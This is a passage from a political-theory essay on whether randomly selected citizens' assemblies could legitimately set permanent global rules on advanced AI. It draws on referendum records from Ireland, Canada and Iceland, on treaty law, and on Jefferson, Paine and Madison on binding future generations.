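Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, base their case on incentives, so it does not depend on whether deliberation changes people's views. A person whose vote is likely to affect the outcome has more reason to study the question, but other people also have more reason to buy that vote. Elected officials have this kind of influence and must face the voters afterwards. Lawmakers drawn by lot have the same influence but don't face voters, since they will leave office however they behave. A trade group can sway them without an explicit bribe by becoming known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who helped it.

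Each obvious remedy has a drawback. Relying on civic duty means expecting members to turn down large rewards even though no single member's honesty can prevent corruption. Punishing members for bad decisions would make cautious people refuse to serve, so the sample would stop resembling the public. Forcing everyone selected to serve would fix that, but Landa and Pevnick think it restricts freedom too much and compare it to *The Hunger Games*. Short terms give lobbyists less time to cultivate members but leave members dependent on the officials who brief them, while longer terms have the opposite effects.

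The argument is theoretical, since no country has replaced its elections with lotteries. But it is a reason to treat the good behaviour of past assemblies as weak evidence of how members would behave with real power. Lobbyists had little incentive to corrupt deliberative polls that nobody was obliged to follow.

An AI company would have more reason to corrupt an assembly that could make permanent rules. Suppose a rule is worth the same amount to the company every year, and the company discounts future income at 5% a year. The rule is worth about 3.5 times the yearly amount if a legislature will repeal it after four years, and 20 times if it lasts forever. The company could therefore justify spending more than five times as much to win over 51 members of a 100-person assembly.

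Guerrero claims that lawmakers drawn by lot would owe donors nothing. *Lottocracy*, a review of his book in Boston Review, questions whether their views would be any less captured than voters' views if powerful interests control the media both groups rely on. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg sees more promise in having randomly selected citizens oversee officials than write laws.

Pénigaud de Mourgues gives the better reply in *The Oasis and the Mirage*. He observed two French citizens' assemblies and argues that critics neglect informal accountability, including members' accountability to one another. He also thinks that an assembly chosen by lot could get its authority only from citizens' consent, so it would probably have to justify itself to them. "Who would ever declare: 'You must obey me, because I am like you'?" he asks. This reply works for an assembly that needs people's cooperation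 year after year, but one that made a single self-enforcing rule and then disbanded would need it only briefly, if at all.

Defenders can also point out that permanence weakens elections. Landa and Pevnick favour elections partly because voters keep the final say, which limits how bad things can get. But if a government passes an irrevocable law, voters can remove the government and still be stuck with the law. Elections keep some of their advantage, because politicians would still have to fear the next one when they passed the law. The comparison is a reason to distrust parliaments' permanent rules, but it does little to make an assembly's more acceptable.

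People normally deal with a bad delegate by withdrawing the delegate's authority. A homeowner can revoke an agent's authority, but that won't undo a sale the agent has already made. Likewise, the public can dismiss delegates who made a permanent rule, but it can't then repeal the rule as it could an ordinary law.

### A lottery for a dictator

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, extended the attack to the whole movement for government by lottery, including what the book's blurb calls its "vision of a unified global order". As Pénigaud de Mourgues reconstructs their argument, voters exercise power together by choosing between programmes and setting limits on what their representatives can do, while a lottery gives people only an equal chance to "exercise unilateral power over others".

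If a country chose a dictator for life by a fair lottery of all its adults, everyone would have the same chance of being chosen. Yet hardly anyone would say that the losers had consented to obey, because somebody else had entered their names in the draw.

The defender's best reply is that one person is a poor sample. Suppose 60% of the public would favour a measure after deliberating. A randomly chosen dictator would favour it 60% of the time, while a majority of 100 randomly chosen people would favour it about 97% of the time. So the assembly is much less arbitrary than the dictator, and anyone who had to live under one of them should choose the assembly. But representing people's views accurately isn't the same as having their consent, and a pollster who could predict the public's considered opinion perfectly would still have no right to command the people who disagreed with it.

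The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed an intermediate case, an enfranchisement lottery, in which only a small random sample of the electorate may vote, after some training. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* argues that both this scheme and fully powered legislatures chosen by lot conflict with rule by the people, which requires that people participate fully and equally in governing themselves. A global assembly with binding power would amount to an enfranchisement lottery on a single question.

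Chance alone doesn't make these schemes objectionable, though. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a system in which everyone votes and officials draw one ballot at random to decide the matter. He considers this democratic, though not majoritarian, because everyone has an equal chance of influencing the outcome. It seems easier to accept than the dictator lottery, even though one person's preference decides in both, because everybody has voted on the actual question and there will be other questions. Over many votes, a group with 30% of the ballots would get its way about 30% of the time. If there were only one draw and its result were permanent, the same group would face a 70% chance of never getting its way.

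Suppose the citizens vote to set up the dictator lottery before anyone draws a name. This is real authorization, at least from those who vote yes, and Landemore asks for something like it when she says that a majority could approve selection by lot. Lafont replies that people who authorize a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can change their minds later. She also says that people can freely consent to blind deference and may benefit from it. So a defender could drop the claim that the assembly is a form of self-government and still maintain that it has authority over the people who agreed to it.

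In Lafont's example, the citizens can at least withdraw their consent. If they couldn't, their agreement would look more like a contract to become a slave. John Stuart Mill thought the law should refuse to enforce such a contract because the person gives up all later use of the freedom that justified it. The comparison is imperfect, since a permanent rule on one subject takes away far less freedom than slavery does, but it becomes closer the more a rule on AI governs.

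### Whether the world has a public

A national citizens' assembly can draw names from a population that the state has already defined. People disagree about whether humanity forms a public of the same kind.

One approach gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He concluded that the principle has to cover everyone any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

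A narrower principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Lafont thinks we need both principles for different purposes. Justice requires people to set fair rules for their dealings with everyone they can't avoid affecting, and democracy requires that those subject to the rules can see themselves as having made them.

For a worldwide rule on advanced AI, the two principles pick out almost the same people, because the rule would affect everyone and everyone would have to obey it. This helps the defenders of a global assembly, since a national parliament would exclude most of those people. Children, people not yet born, and digital minds, if they turn out to have interests, are still hard cases. But both principles entitle people to a say, and a 1 in 80 million chance of having one is less than that.

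Other critics doubt that drawing the boundary correctly is enough. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), the political theorist David Miller argued that democracy works best among people who trust and identify with one another. Otherwise a minority has little reason to expect the majority to take its interests seriously. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a state owes its citizens a special justification because it coerces them in their own name. Existing international institutions act for governments, so in his view they don't have that relationship with individuals.

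One can reply that institutions often come before solidarity. Many nations developed a common public only after a state had ruled them for some time. Nagel himself expected global institutions to serve the powerful at first, and thought that people would then demand that they become more just. But a rule that nobody can change cannot gain legitimacy this way, or in the way Landemore hopes her AI constitution will.

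### What international law allows

International law has no rule that lets a citizens' assembly bind anyone. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), even a treaty between governments creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 requires a state outside the treaty to accept any such obligation expressly and in writing. So if every government but one adopted an assembly's text as a treaty, the treaty would not bind the remaining one.

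International law can sometimes bind states that haven't signed a treaty. States can develop customary rules through their practice, and a few norms, such as the ban on genocide, bind every state. But these few norms depend on acceptance by the international community of states as a whole, and a later norm of the same standing can modify them. An assembly could perhaps encourage states to accept such a norm, but it couldn't create one by voting.

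Defenders of an assembly can object that the consent of states is a poor substitute for the consent of people, because a dictator can sign a treaty for millions who never chose him. This is a serious objection to the present system, but it doesn't show that an assembly those millions also didn't choose has the dictator's legal powers.

The law protects states less once they consent. Under Article 56, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General answered that it could do so only if all the other parties agreed. Treaty law already allows commitments that no single party can lawfully leave on its own. But the parties can always end a treaty together, and a state that simply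 breaks one often goes unpunished. If AI systems enforced the treaty, states might no longer be able to do either.

### Starting closer to home

In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz would rather spend the money on smaller assemblies. Verhulst co-founded the GovLab, a governance research centre in New York, and Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext. They argue that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level, and that global deliberations tend to produce recommendations too broad to implement. Local assemblies would know how people use AI in their hospitals and schools. Residents could watch and influence decisions, which builds trust and a kind of informal community consent. The GovLab's database lists 153 examples of what the two call AI localism.

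A later article, DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, adds that local governments can test a rule and adapt it quickly. This advantage matters most here. If a city adopts a bad policy on AI in schools, it can drop the policy and other cities can learn from the mistake. With a permanent global rule, there would be no other places to compare results with, and no way to change the rule if it worked badly.

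The objection that a global assembly couldn't enforce its decisions is about feasibility, and advanced AI might remove that obstacle by making worldwide enforcement possible. Whether the assembly has the authority to bind people would then be a more urgent question, since people can safely ignore an assembly that can't enforce anything.

Localism is limited by jurisdiction. A city can decide how its hospitals use AI, but it can't stop a company on another continent from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Verhulst and Chwalisz want local deliberation to inform global governance. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a similar option among five for public participation in AI governance. Partner organizations would hold local dialogues within a common framework, press for changes in their own areas and pool the findings in a global report. Many more people could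 take part than in one assembly of 100, though governments would still have to agree on any rule that applied across borders.

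## The case for an assembly that proposes and others who ratify

An assembly can avoid much of the dispute about its authority by leaving the final decision to voters or governments. A defender of this arrangement can accept Lafont's view that a sample has no right to bind the people it left out, and still agree with Fishkin that the sample's considered judgment is worth having.

A decision of this importance needs both careful judgment and authorization, and few groups can supply both. Most people can vote but can't spend eleven weeks studying AI, so a hundred people drawn by lot should do the studying and draft a proposal. Nobody has authorized those hundred to decide, so everyone else should then vote on it. People who lose the vote would still have to obey the rule, but each of them would have had a vote on it, instead of a 1 in 80 million chance of a seat in the assembly.

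Voters wouldn't need to learn everything the members learned. They could treat the assembly's endorsement as one piece of evidence and ignore it if they distrusted the assembly. This answers much of the complaint about blind deference, as long as voters have heard of the assembly and the text on the ballot is the one its members wrote. Canada, Ireland and Iceland have all tried something like this.

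### What voters did with the proposals

In 2004, an assembly drawn by lot in British Columbia recommended the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. The government put the proposal to a referendum in May 2005, and the ballot named the assembly as its source. According to Elections BC's *Report of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2006), 57.69% voted yes, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. But the proposal failed because the rules required 60% overall as well as a majority in 60% of the districts, as FairVote's *BC-STV* explains. The government held a second referendum on the same system in 2009, and support fell to 39.1%, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

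Ontario's assembly had 103 members and recommended a mixed electoral system, with some seats filled in proportion to parties' votes. IRPP, a Canadian policy institute, reports that only 36.9% voted for it in the 2007 referendum. The Government of Ontario's *Electoral System Referendum Act, 2007* set a 60% threshold, but the proposal would have failed under a simple majority too.

Ireland has the best-known successes. A convention that mixed 66 citizens drawn by lot with 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the convention had also narrowly backed. Accounts of the Irish model usually leave out the second vote. The 2018 abortion referendum followed an assembly of citizens only. Glennon notes in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (2024) that 64% of the assembly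 favoured abortion without restriction and that 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change that allowed it.

| Vote | Proposal | Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | New voting system | 57.7% | Fell short of the 60% threshold |
| Ontario, 2007 | New voting system | 36.9% | Rejected |
| British Columbia, 2009 | Same system as in 2005 | 39.1% | Rejected |
| Iceland, 2012 | Draft constitution as a basis for a new one | 66.9% | Parliament never enacted it |
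| Ireland, 2015 | Same-sex marriage | 62.1% | Adopted |
| Ireland, 2015 | Lower minimum age for presidents | 26.9% | Rejected |
| Ireland, 2018 | Allowing abortion | 66.4% | Adopted |
| Ireland, 2018 | Removing the offence of blasphemy | 64.9% | Adopted |
| Ireland, 2024 | Wider definition of the family | 32.3% | Rejected |
| Ireland, 2024 | Recognition of care in families | 26.1% | Rejected |
| Yukon, 2025 | Ranked ballots | 56.2% | Non-binding, and the incoming premier opposed it |

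A majority voted yes in six of these eleven votes, but only three votes changed the law, all in Ireland. The table also makes assemblies look slightly more successful than they are, because governments choose which recommendations to put to voters. For example, an assembly proposed fixed terms for parliament, but Irish governments have never held a referendum on them.

The close match between 64% and 66% in the abortion case does not show that the assembly led the public, because a good sample should agree with the public fairly often even if the public pays no attention to it. Glennon partly credits an existing consensus for liberalizing the law. She also thinks it helped that the government had published a detailed scheme, so voters could see what a yes vote would mean.

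The successful Irish proposals concerned marriage, abortion and blasphemy, on which most voters had held opinions for years. The Canadian assemblies asked people to adopt vote-counting methods that many had never heard of. A rule for advanced AI might be more like a voting system than like marriage, since it would be technical and its effects hard to picture. If so, the discouraging Canadian results are probably the better guide.

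There is some evidence that assemblies can help voters with unfamiliar questions. Már and Gastil (2021) studied American voters' reactions to panels of citizens who assess ballot measures. Reading a panel's findings could change people's votes and improved their knowledge more than an ordinary voter pamphlet did. These effects hardly depended on whether readers trusted the panel. On average, readers were unsure about such panels or leaned towards distrust, and learning that a panel had heard balanced testimony seems to have lowered their trust further.

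### When officials change the text or ignore the vote

Ireland's government held two more referendums in March 2024, after an assembly on gender equality made 45 recommendations. One concerned a 1937 clause about a woman's life within the home, which the assembly wanted to replace with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. A parliamentary committee kept this strong wording. The government's version said only that the state would "strive to support" care, and only care within families. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes the assembly's version as an attempt to give carers social and economic rights that they could enforce in court, which the government's version did not do.

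The other amendment would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to "other durable relationships". JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) says this phrase differed from the parliamentary committee's recommendation. It quotes Laura Cahillane, a law lecturer, as saying that opposition parties had warned the government about confusing wording but the government had shown little interest in listening.

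Opinion polls had shown a clear majority for the family amendment, but 67.7% voted against it (America, 2024). Nearly three quarters voted against the care amendment. Almost every party in parliament had supported both amendments. International IDEA's *Ireland* (2024) puts turnout at 44.4%.

The Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) includes a survey of people who voted. Of those who voted no on the family amendment, 38% said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined and open to interpretation, and 32% said the wording was confusing or unclear. On the care amendment, 24% of no voters complained of unclear wording. The government had approved the proposals only thirteen weeks before the vote, and the Commission now recommends publishing an amendment at least sixteen weeks ahead.

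Nobody knows whether the assembly's own text would have passed. Some people voted no because the amendments did too little for carers, and others because, like the Catholic bishops, they thought the amendments weakened marriage and motherhood. A stronger text would have won over some of the first group but added to the second. Because of the rewriting, voters never saw what the assembly's members had agreed on, so the result can't be treated as a verdict on the assembly.

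Iceland's voters approved a draft constitution, but parliament never adopted it. According to nordics.info's *Iceland’s Constitutional Revision and the “New Constitution”*, 1,000 people chosen at random first met to set out the values a constitution should express. Voters then elected 25 drafters from 522 candidates, so the drafters were not a citizens' assembly in the usual sense. The Supreme Court annulled the election over doubts about the secrecy of the ballot, but parliament appointed the winners anyway. They published drafts every week, considered 323 proposals from the public and finished in four months with a unanimous vote.

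In October 2012, Icelanders voted by 73,408 to 36,252 to make the draft the basis of a new constitution, according to the National Electoral Commission's *Outcome of the counting of votes cast in the referendum* (2012). About two thirds of those who answered the question were in favour, on a turnout of 49%. But the vote was advisory, and Iceland's existing constitution requires parliament to pass any change twice, with an election in between. Some members of parliament became less supportive of the draft, partly because legal scholars doubted that the parts it borrowed from other constitutions fitted together. The coalition that took office in 2013 felt no obligation to continue, and by 2024 no parliament had enacted the draft.

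Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist and one of the 25 drafters, argues in *Chain of Legitimacy* that a parliament undermines its own legitimacy if it sets aside the result of such a vote. Voters had approved the draft only as a basis, however, so members of parliament could reasonably think they were free to change it. But it is hard to see how that freedom could include abandoning the draft.

The Yukon vote of November 2025 repeated the pattern on a small scale. An assembly of 38 randomly chosen people proposed ranked ballots, and CKOM (2025) reports that 10,186 of 18,130 voters agreed. On the same day, voters elected a government whose leader, Currie Dixon, disagreed with the proposal. He called the exercise "a waste of money" (*Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly*, 2025) and said only that his government would take the result into account.

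Officials have even more freedom to reject or change an assembly's proposals when no referendum follows. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a count showing that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from France's citizens' convention on climate and watered down or otherwise changed another 37%.

A global proposal would depend on 193 governments rather than one, and each could soften the text before the vote, set a threshold that defeats it or ignore the result. The obvious protection is to fix the procedure before the assembly meets. The governments would promise to put the text to a vote unaltered, and would state what majority it needs and what they must do if it wins. British Columbia's government did most of this, so nobody could fairly accuse it of cheating when the proposal narrowly failed.

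### Whether people outside the assembly accept the result

Researchers have also used survey experiments to study how people react to decisions they had no part in making. Germann and colleagues gave 1,309 people in Ireland descriptions of a fictitious political decision. They randomly varied whether an assembly had taken part, whether the final decision followed its recommendation, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. Every respondent read about an outcome that went against their own stated preference. Winners tend to accept a decision however it is made, so the researchers looked at whether the procedure made losers more willing to accept it.

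Respondents thought the process fairer, and were more willing to accept losing, when an assembly had taken part. But this benefit largely disappeared when the final decision went against the assembly's advice. The loss was no smaller when fellow voters overruled the assembly than when politicians did, though the researchers had expected people to mind less if voters did it. A referendum raised perceived fairness and acceptance considerably compared with a vote in parliament, whether or not there had been an assembly. The gains from assemblies were mainly among people with little trust in politics.

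These results support combining an assembly with a referendum, but the combination works best when voters agree with the assembly, and guaranteeing that agreement would make the referendum pointless. If voters reject the assembly's text, the assembly will have done little to make the losers more willing to accept the result.

Selecting members by lottery may add less to an assembly's legitimacy than its defenders suppose. In *The right kind of participation?*, Jacobs and Kaufmann found that people considered a decision process with a mini-public more legitimate than one without any citizen participation, but no more legitimate than one in which anybody could volunteer to take part. This is a problem for theorists who think an assembly's legitimacy comes from random selection. It matters less for a body that only makes proposals, because the lottery would still keep organized interests from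 filling its seats.

Evidence is mixed on whether the public wants assemblies to have binding power. In the Sciences Po survey of four European countries, majorities wanted governments to be obliged to carry out what assemblies recommend. Goldberg (2021), in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, found nearly the opposite among 167 students in Stuttgart, who wanted an assembly's authority to be small and clearly limited and its membership to be as representative and inclusive as possible. In her conjoint experiment, the students judged imaginary assemblies whose features varied at random, which let her estimate how much each feature mattered. The assemblies could give advice that officials would edit, give advice that went forward unedited, send a proposal to a referendum, or make a binding decision.

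The sample was small, and students aren't typical citizens. But Goldberg first gave them arguments for and against the various designs, including Lafont's critique, while the people who answered the European survey may never have heard a case against binding assemblies. People may like the idea at first and become more cautious once they think about who would be bound, but a difference between Stuttgart students and everybody else would explain both results just as well.

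Germann and colleagues also cite a finding by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien (2020) that people tend to see assembly members as more like themselves than elected politicians are. Lafont would say that this impression misleads them. It does less harm when the assembly only makes proposals, because voters who see the members as similar to themselves can still read the proposal and vote no.

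Much less is known about how people would view global bodies. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). Support depended on how the survey described the government, and in most of the countries a majority favoured one that was democratic and dealt only with global issues. But respondents were judging an imaginary government, and their answers didn't bind them to anything. Even a real vote in favour may not produce a working constitution. Icelanders voted in 2012 to base a new constitution on a draft written by a citizens' council, but parliament never adopted it.

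### Landemore's plan for a constitution in three tiers

Landemore published the most detailed global design in August 2026. She would prefer a long, in-person process in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. But she doubts there is time, so she proposes starting with something faster and later replacing it with slower, better procedures.

The first tier is a consultation through AI models. Hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, so the companies could ask them all, in the same week, what AI should do for them and what it should never do. The models would combine the answers into a short interim text within months. Landemore wants the results broken down by region so that averaging doesn't hide disagreements. She expects that many people in Western countries would stress individual privacy, while more people in India and Africa would stress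 development and control over their own data.

The second tier is a worldwide online deliberation. People would talk in real time, with AI systems running the discussions, and would test and correct the interim text. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, points to Engaged California, a state platform where residents deliberate about AI and work, as a small version already in operation. The plan also builds on other consultations run by companies and governments, some in dozens of countries.

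The third tier adds the local and national assemblies and referendums, and then the final global assembly, which Landemore would like the United Nations to convene.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. People who use chatbots are not a representative sample of humanity. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. It would also be hard to check how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. A debate among several models would leave a record of the disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, adds that democratic institutions currently lack the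 capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. This is a problem for the second tier as well.

Another difficulty is that the national referendums would take place before the global assembly had settled the final text, so the assembly could change what voters had approved. Iceland's voters also approved a basis for a final text, and parliament treated it as a suggestion. If voters are to authorize the commitment, the finished text has to go back to them. Landemore could add this second vote without changing much else in the proposal.

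The omission hardly matters for Landemore's text because it is meant to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She admits that governments violate the Declaration daily, but thinks a shared text gives a coalition something to organize around.

The history of the Universal Declaration supports the division between proposing and ratifying more strongly than she suggests. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, but it was not a binding treaty. States then spent 18 years negotiating two covenants that turned most of its principles into law, and the covenants took another ten years to get enough ratifications to come into force. Each covenant binds only the states that joined it. The declaration had moral influence from the start, but most of its legal force came later, as states consented to be bound.

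### Whether later people could correct the exclusions

Landemore defends her plan's unrepresentative first draft by pointing to constitutions that men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights fits this pattern too, since much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on it.

But each of those corrections needed a way to change the text or its effects. American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920 because the Constitution had an amendment procedure, which legislatures made up almost entirely of men agreed to use. The Constitution blocked that procedure in two cases. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. During those twenty years, the people with most at stake had no vote, and nobody else could lawfully help them by amending the clause. It also barred any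 amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

Ireland offers a more recent test, in which the only people missing from the electorate were those too young to vote. In 1983, 67% of voters approved a constitutional amendment that protected the life of the unborn and so made abortion almost impossible to legalize. That was as good a ratification as any country could hope for, but in 2018, 66% voted to remove the amendment. Nobody under 52 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983. DW's *Ireland* (2024) lists divorce and same-sex marriage among the other changes that Irish voters have made by referendum.

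If the drafters of 1983 had been able to make their amendment permanent, the ratification would have been just as real, but the people who won in 2018 would never have had a vote. So ratification can give an assembly the authority it lacks over its contemporaries, but it doesn't give the assembly or the ratifiers authority over people who come later. A large majority doesn't change this, because those later people can't vote in the ratification.

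None of this refutes Landemore, because she wants a text that later assemblies can replace. But she also says that if time runs out, the world would at least have the interim text, which would be the least representative draft. That would be dangerous if someone had built AI systems to enforce it permanently.

### What a world ratification would need

The nearest thing to a global ratification procedure is the one for amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). It then binds every member, even those that voted no, because they accepted this procedure when they joined. A citizens' assembly's text could in principle follow this route, but any of those five governments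 could block it, and the public would not necessarily get a vote.

A world referendum would give people that vote, but somebody would have to organize it for more than five billion adults. The largest election so far, India's in 2024, had about 642 million voters and took six weeks. Many countries have no reliable list of who is entitled to vote. Voters would also need time to understand the proposal, and thirteen weeks was not enough for voters in a country of five million people to understand one disputed phrase.

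The organizers would then have to decide what counts as winning. If a simple majority of the world's voters were enough, the seven most populous countries, with slightly over half of humanity, could in theory outvote all the others. If each country had one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN could win with less than 5% of the world's people. A double majority, which requires most voters and most states to agree, guards against both. Switzerland and Australia use this rule for constitutional changes, and British Columbia applied a similar rule on a smaller scale by requiring votes across its districts.

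A double majority requirement deliberately makes change harder. In 1977, 62% of Australian voters approved a proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day, but it failed because only three of the six states had a majority in favour. This bias towards doing nothing seems right for a permanent rule, since people can vote again on a proposal they wrongly rejected but can't undo one they wrongly approved. The exception is an emergency in which waiting is also irreversible, because a minority of states that blocked action would then be making the permanent choice.

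Double majorities depend on honest votes, which many governments would not allow. V-Dem's estimate that 72% of people live in autocracies includes India, where elections are still competitive, so the share who couldn't vote freely in a referendum is smaller, but it is still large enough to decide the outcome. Suppose autocracies with 40% of the world's voters reported 99% in favour. The proposal would then need only about a sixth of voters elsewhere to reach half of the total. If the same governments reported 99% against, about five sixths of voters elsewhere would have to vote yes.

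Leaving those countries out would keep the count trustworthy, but it would bind billions of people who never chose their rulers without giving them a say. Accepting a government's signature in place of a referendum would respect international law but wouldn't show that the population agreed. Independent researchers could interview random samples in such countries, but people who fear the police may not answer truthfully, and a survey isn't a vote. The most defensible arrangement is probably to bind only places that have ratified the rule freely and let others join when they can. That could work for a treaty on research or safety standards, but a worldwide ban on some kind of AI would have gaps where outside inspection is hardest.

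Another design is meant to build consent from below. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes that local assemblies join to form larger ones, which draw their members from the smaller ones. The difficulty is keeping everyone's chances equal as people move up through the layers. This would be simple if each assembly had one member. A computer puts the whole population in random order, and each assembly's seat goes to whichever of its constituents ranks highest. The person who ranks highest in a country must also rank highest in her city, so the national member always comes from a city assembly, and everyone in the country has the same chance of being chosen. Halpern and colleagues extend the method to assemblies of any size. Where regions nest neatly inside one another, they can also guarantee each region its proportional number of seats, rounded down.

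The lowest-level assemblies are attractive for ratification because people sign up to them, which is closer to consent than being on a list from which strangers draw names. A global text could also go back to the assemblies that sent members. But samples would still be approving the work of other samples, and people who had never signed up would not have authorized anything.

Governments could start with something much smaller. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, urged its chairs to build public participation into the structure of AI governance and connect local deliberation with decisions at the top. That would give an assembly somebody to send proposals to, which the global level mostly lacks.

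Whoever ratifies a permanent rule should vote separately on whether it should be permanent. A person may vote for an irrevocable ban only because the alternative on the ballot is no ban. On Iceland's six-question ballot, 74% of voters wanted natural resources not in private hands to become national property, while 51% wanted the constitution to provide for a national church. A world ballot could likewise ask separately whether people support the rule and whether later voters should be able to repeal it.

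A second vote after some years would help too. British Columbia's voters gave the same proposal 58% and then 39% within four years, so a single result is a weak basis for anything permanent. The province's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform had asked for a review after three elections under the new system. Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite* (2025) records that a committee of the territory's legislature wanted residents to vote before any change and again after a trial period. A trial of a rule on AI would show people what they were agreeing to, as long as someone could still switch off the enforcement if they voted no.

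## The case that no living body may make commitments permanent

Even a referendum of every adult alive would leave out most of the people a permanent rule would govern. About 130 million people are born each year, so in a little over sixty years the rule would have governed more people born after the assembly met than the eight billion alive at the time. If the rule lasted a million years, which *AGI and Lock-in* treats as feasible, then at that rate those eight billion would be less than 0.01% of everyone who ever lived under it.

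A lottery can't select future people, because they don't exist yet. Organizers can reserve seats for the young, but an 18-year-old is no more a sample of the people of 2126 than a 60-year-old is. The decision may also affect who comes to exist, so there is no fixed set of future people to represent. For example, a charter that forbade digital minds would prevent the existence of most of the beings who might have objected to it.

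### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison, written in Paris on 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind the next. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but not use it up.

Jefferson argued that no man has a natural right to charge his land with debts that outlive him, because he could then spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. A society has no more rights than its members have between them, so it can't do this either. The law may make an heir pay his father's debts, but only because both belong to a society that finds the rule convenient. Successive generations have no such society above them, and Jefferson compared them to independent nations. He concluded that a generation may borrow only what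 it can repay in its own time, and that its constitution and laws also expire with it.

Jefferson measured a generation by the time it takes for a majority of the adults who made a decision to die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and lived to those ages. It would contain 617,703 people, including 348,417 over 21, and half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years. People live much longer now, so the same method would probably give 35 or 40 years.

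Jefferson expected the objection that later people can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that the power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date, because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. Laws therefore tend to stay in force after they lose support. A company that profited from a rule on AI would likewise only have to block its repeal to keep it in force.

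Agmon (2016) argues in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* that Jefferson's scheme fails by its own standard of consent. Agmon calls people who come of age just after a vote a lost generation, because they must wait up to 19 years for the next one. Those who never agreed to majority rule haven't consented to the result either. Voting every four years would shorten the wait, but Agmon expects more frequent votes to bring more turmoil. The philosopher Michael Otsuka is less worried about instability, because Britain and Israel can change their constitutions by a simple majority and seldom make large changes.

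Agmon seems right that no timetable can secure everyone's consent. But this refutes only the claim that people must have agreed to every law they live under. They could still have a right to change those laws, and that right would be enough to support the case against permanent commitments.

### A law made for ever

Thomas Paine argued in *The Rights of Man* (1791) that Parliament could act for the people who had delegated power to it, but that nobody could have delegated power over posterity. He was replying to Edmund Burke, who had quoted the English Parliament of 1689, which submitted itself and its posterity to King William and Queen Mary for ever, as proof that the English had given up the right to choose their own government. Paine held that old laws keep their force because living people could repeal them and don't, and this "non-repealing passes for consent". By this reasoning, a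 clause that forbids repeal has no authority over later generations, because they cannot consent to it by choosing not to repeal it.

Paine added that Parliament had no power to carry out such a clause, and he was right. Later parliaments rewrote the rules of succession, most recently in 2013, when Parliament ended the preference for sons over older daughters. If AI systems could enforce a rule indefinitely, later people would lose this practical protection and have only the moral argument.

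The National Convention's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* of 1793 made the principle constitutional law in France. Under Article 28, a people always has the right to revise its constitution, and one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. French voters ratified the constitution, but the Convention suspended it because of the war and replaced it in 1795.

Article 28 raises a puzzle, because a right that a people *always* has is itself a rule for every later generation. If nobody may bind the future, the French of 1793 could not guarantee their descendants even the right to revise their constitution. One answer is that the guarantee restricts later generations very little, since they can change anything except their successors' freedom to do the same.

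### What Madison thought the living owe

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that a constitution which expired on schedule would never earn the respect that comes with age, would encourage factions, and might leave the country with no government if people failed to agree on a new one in time. He argued that if ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them. People would fight over the new rules as the expiry date approached, and would have less reason to work for distant rewards.

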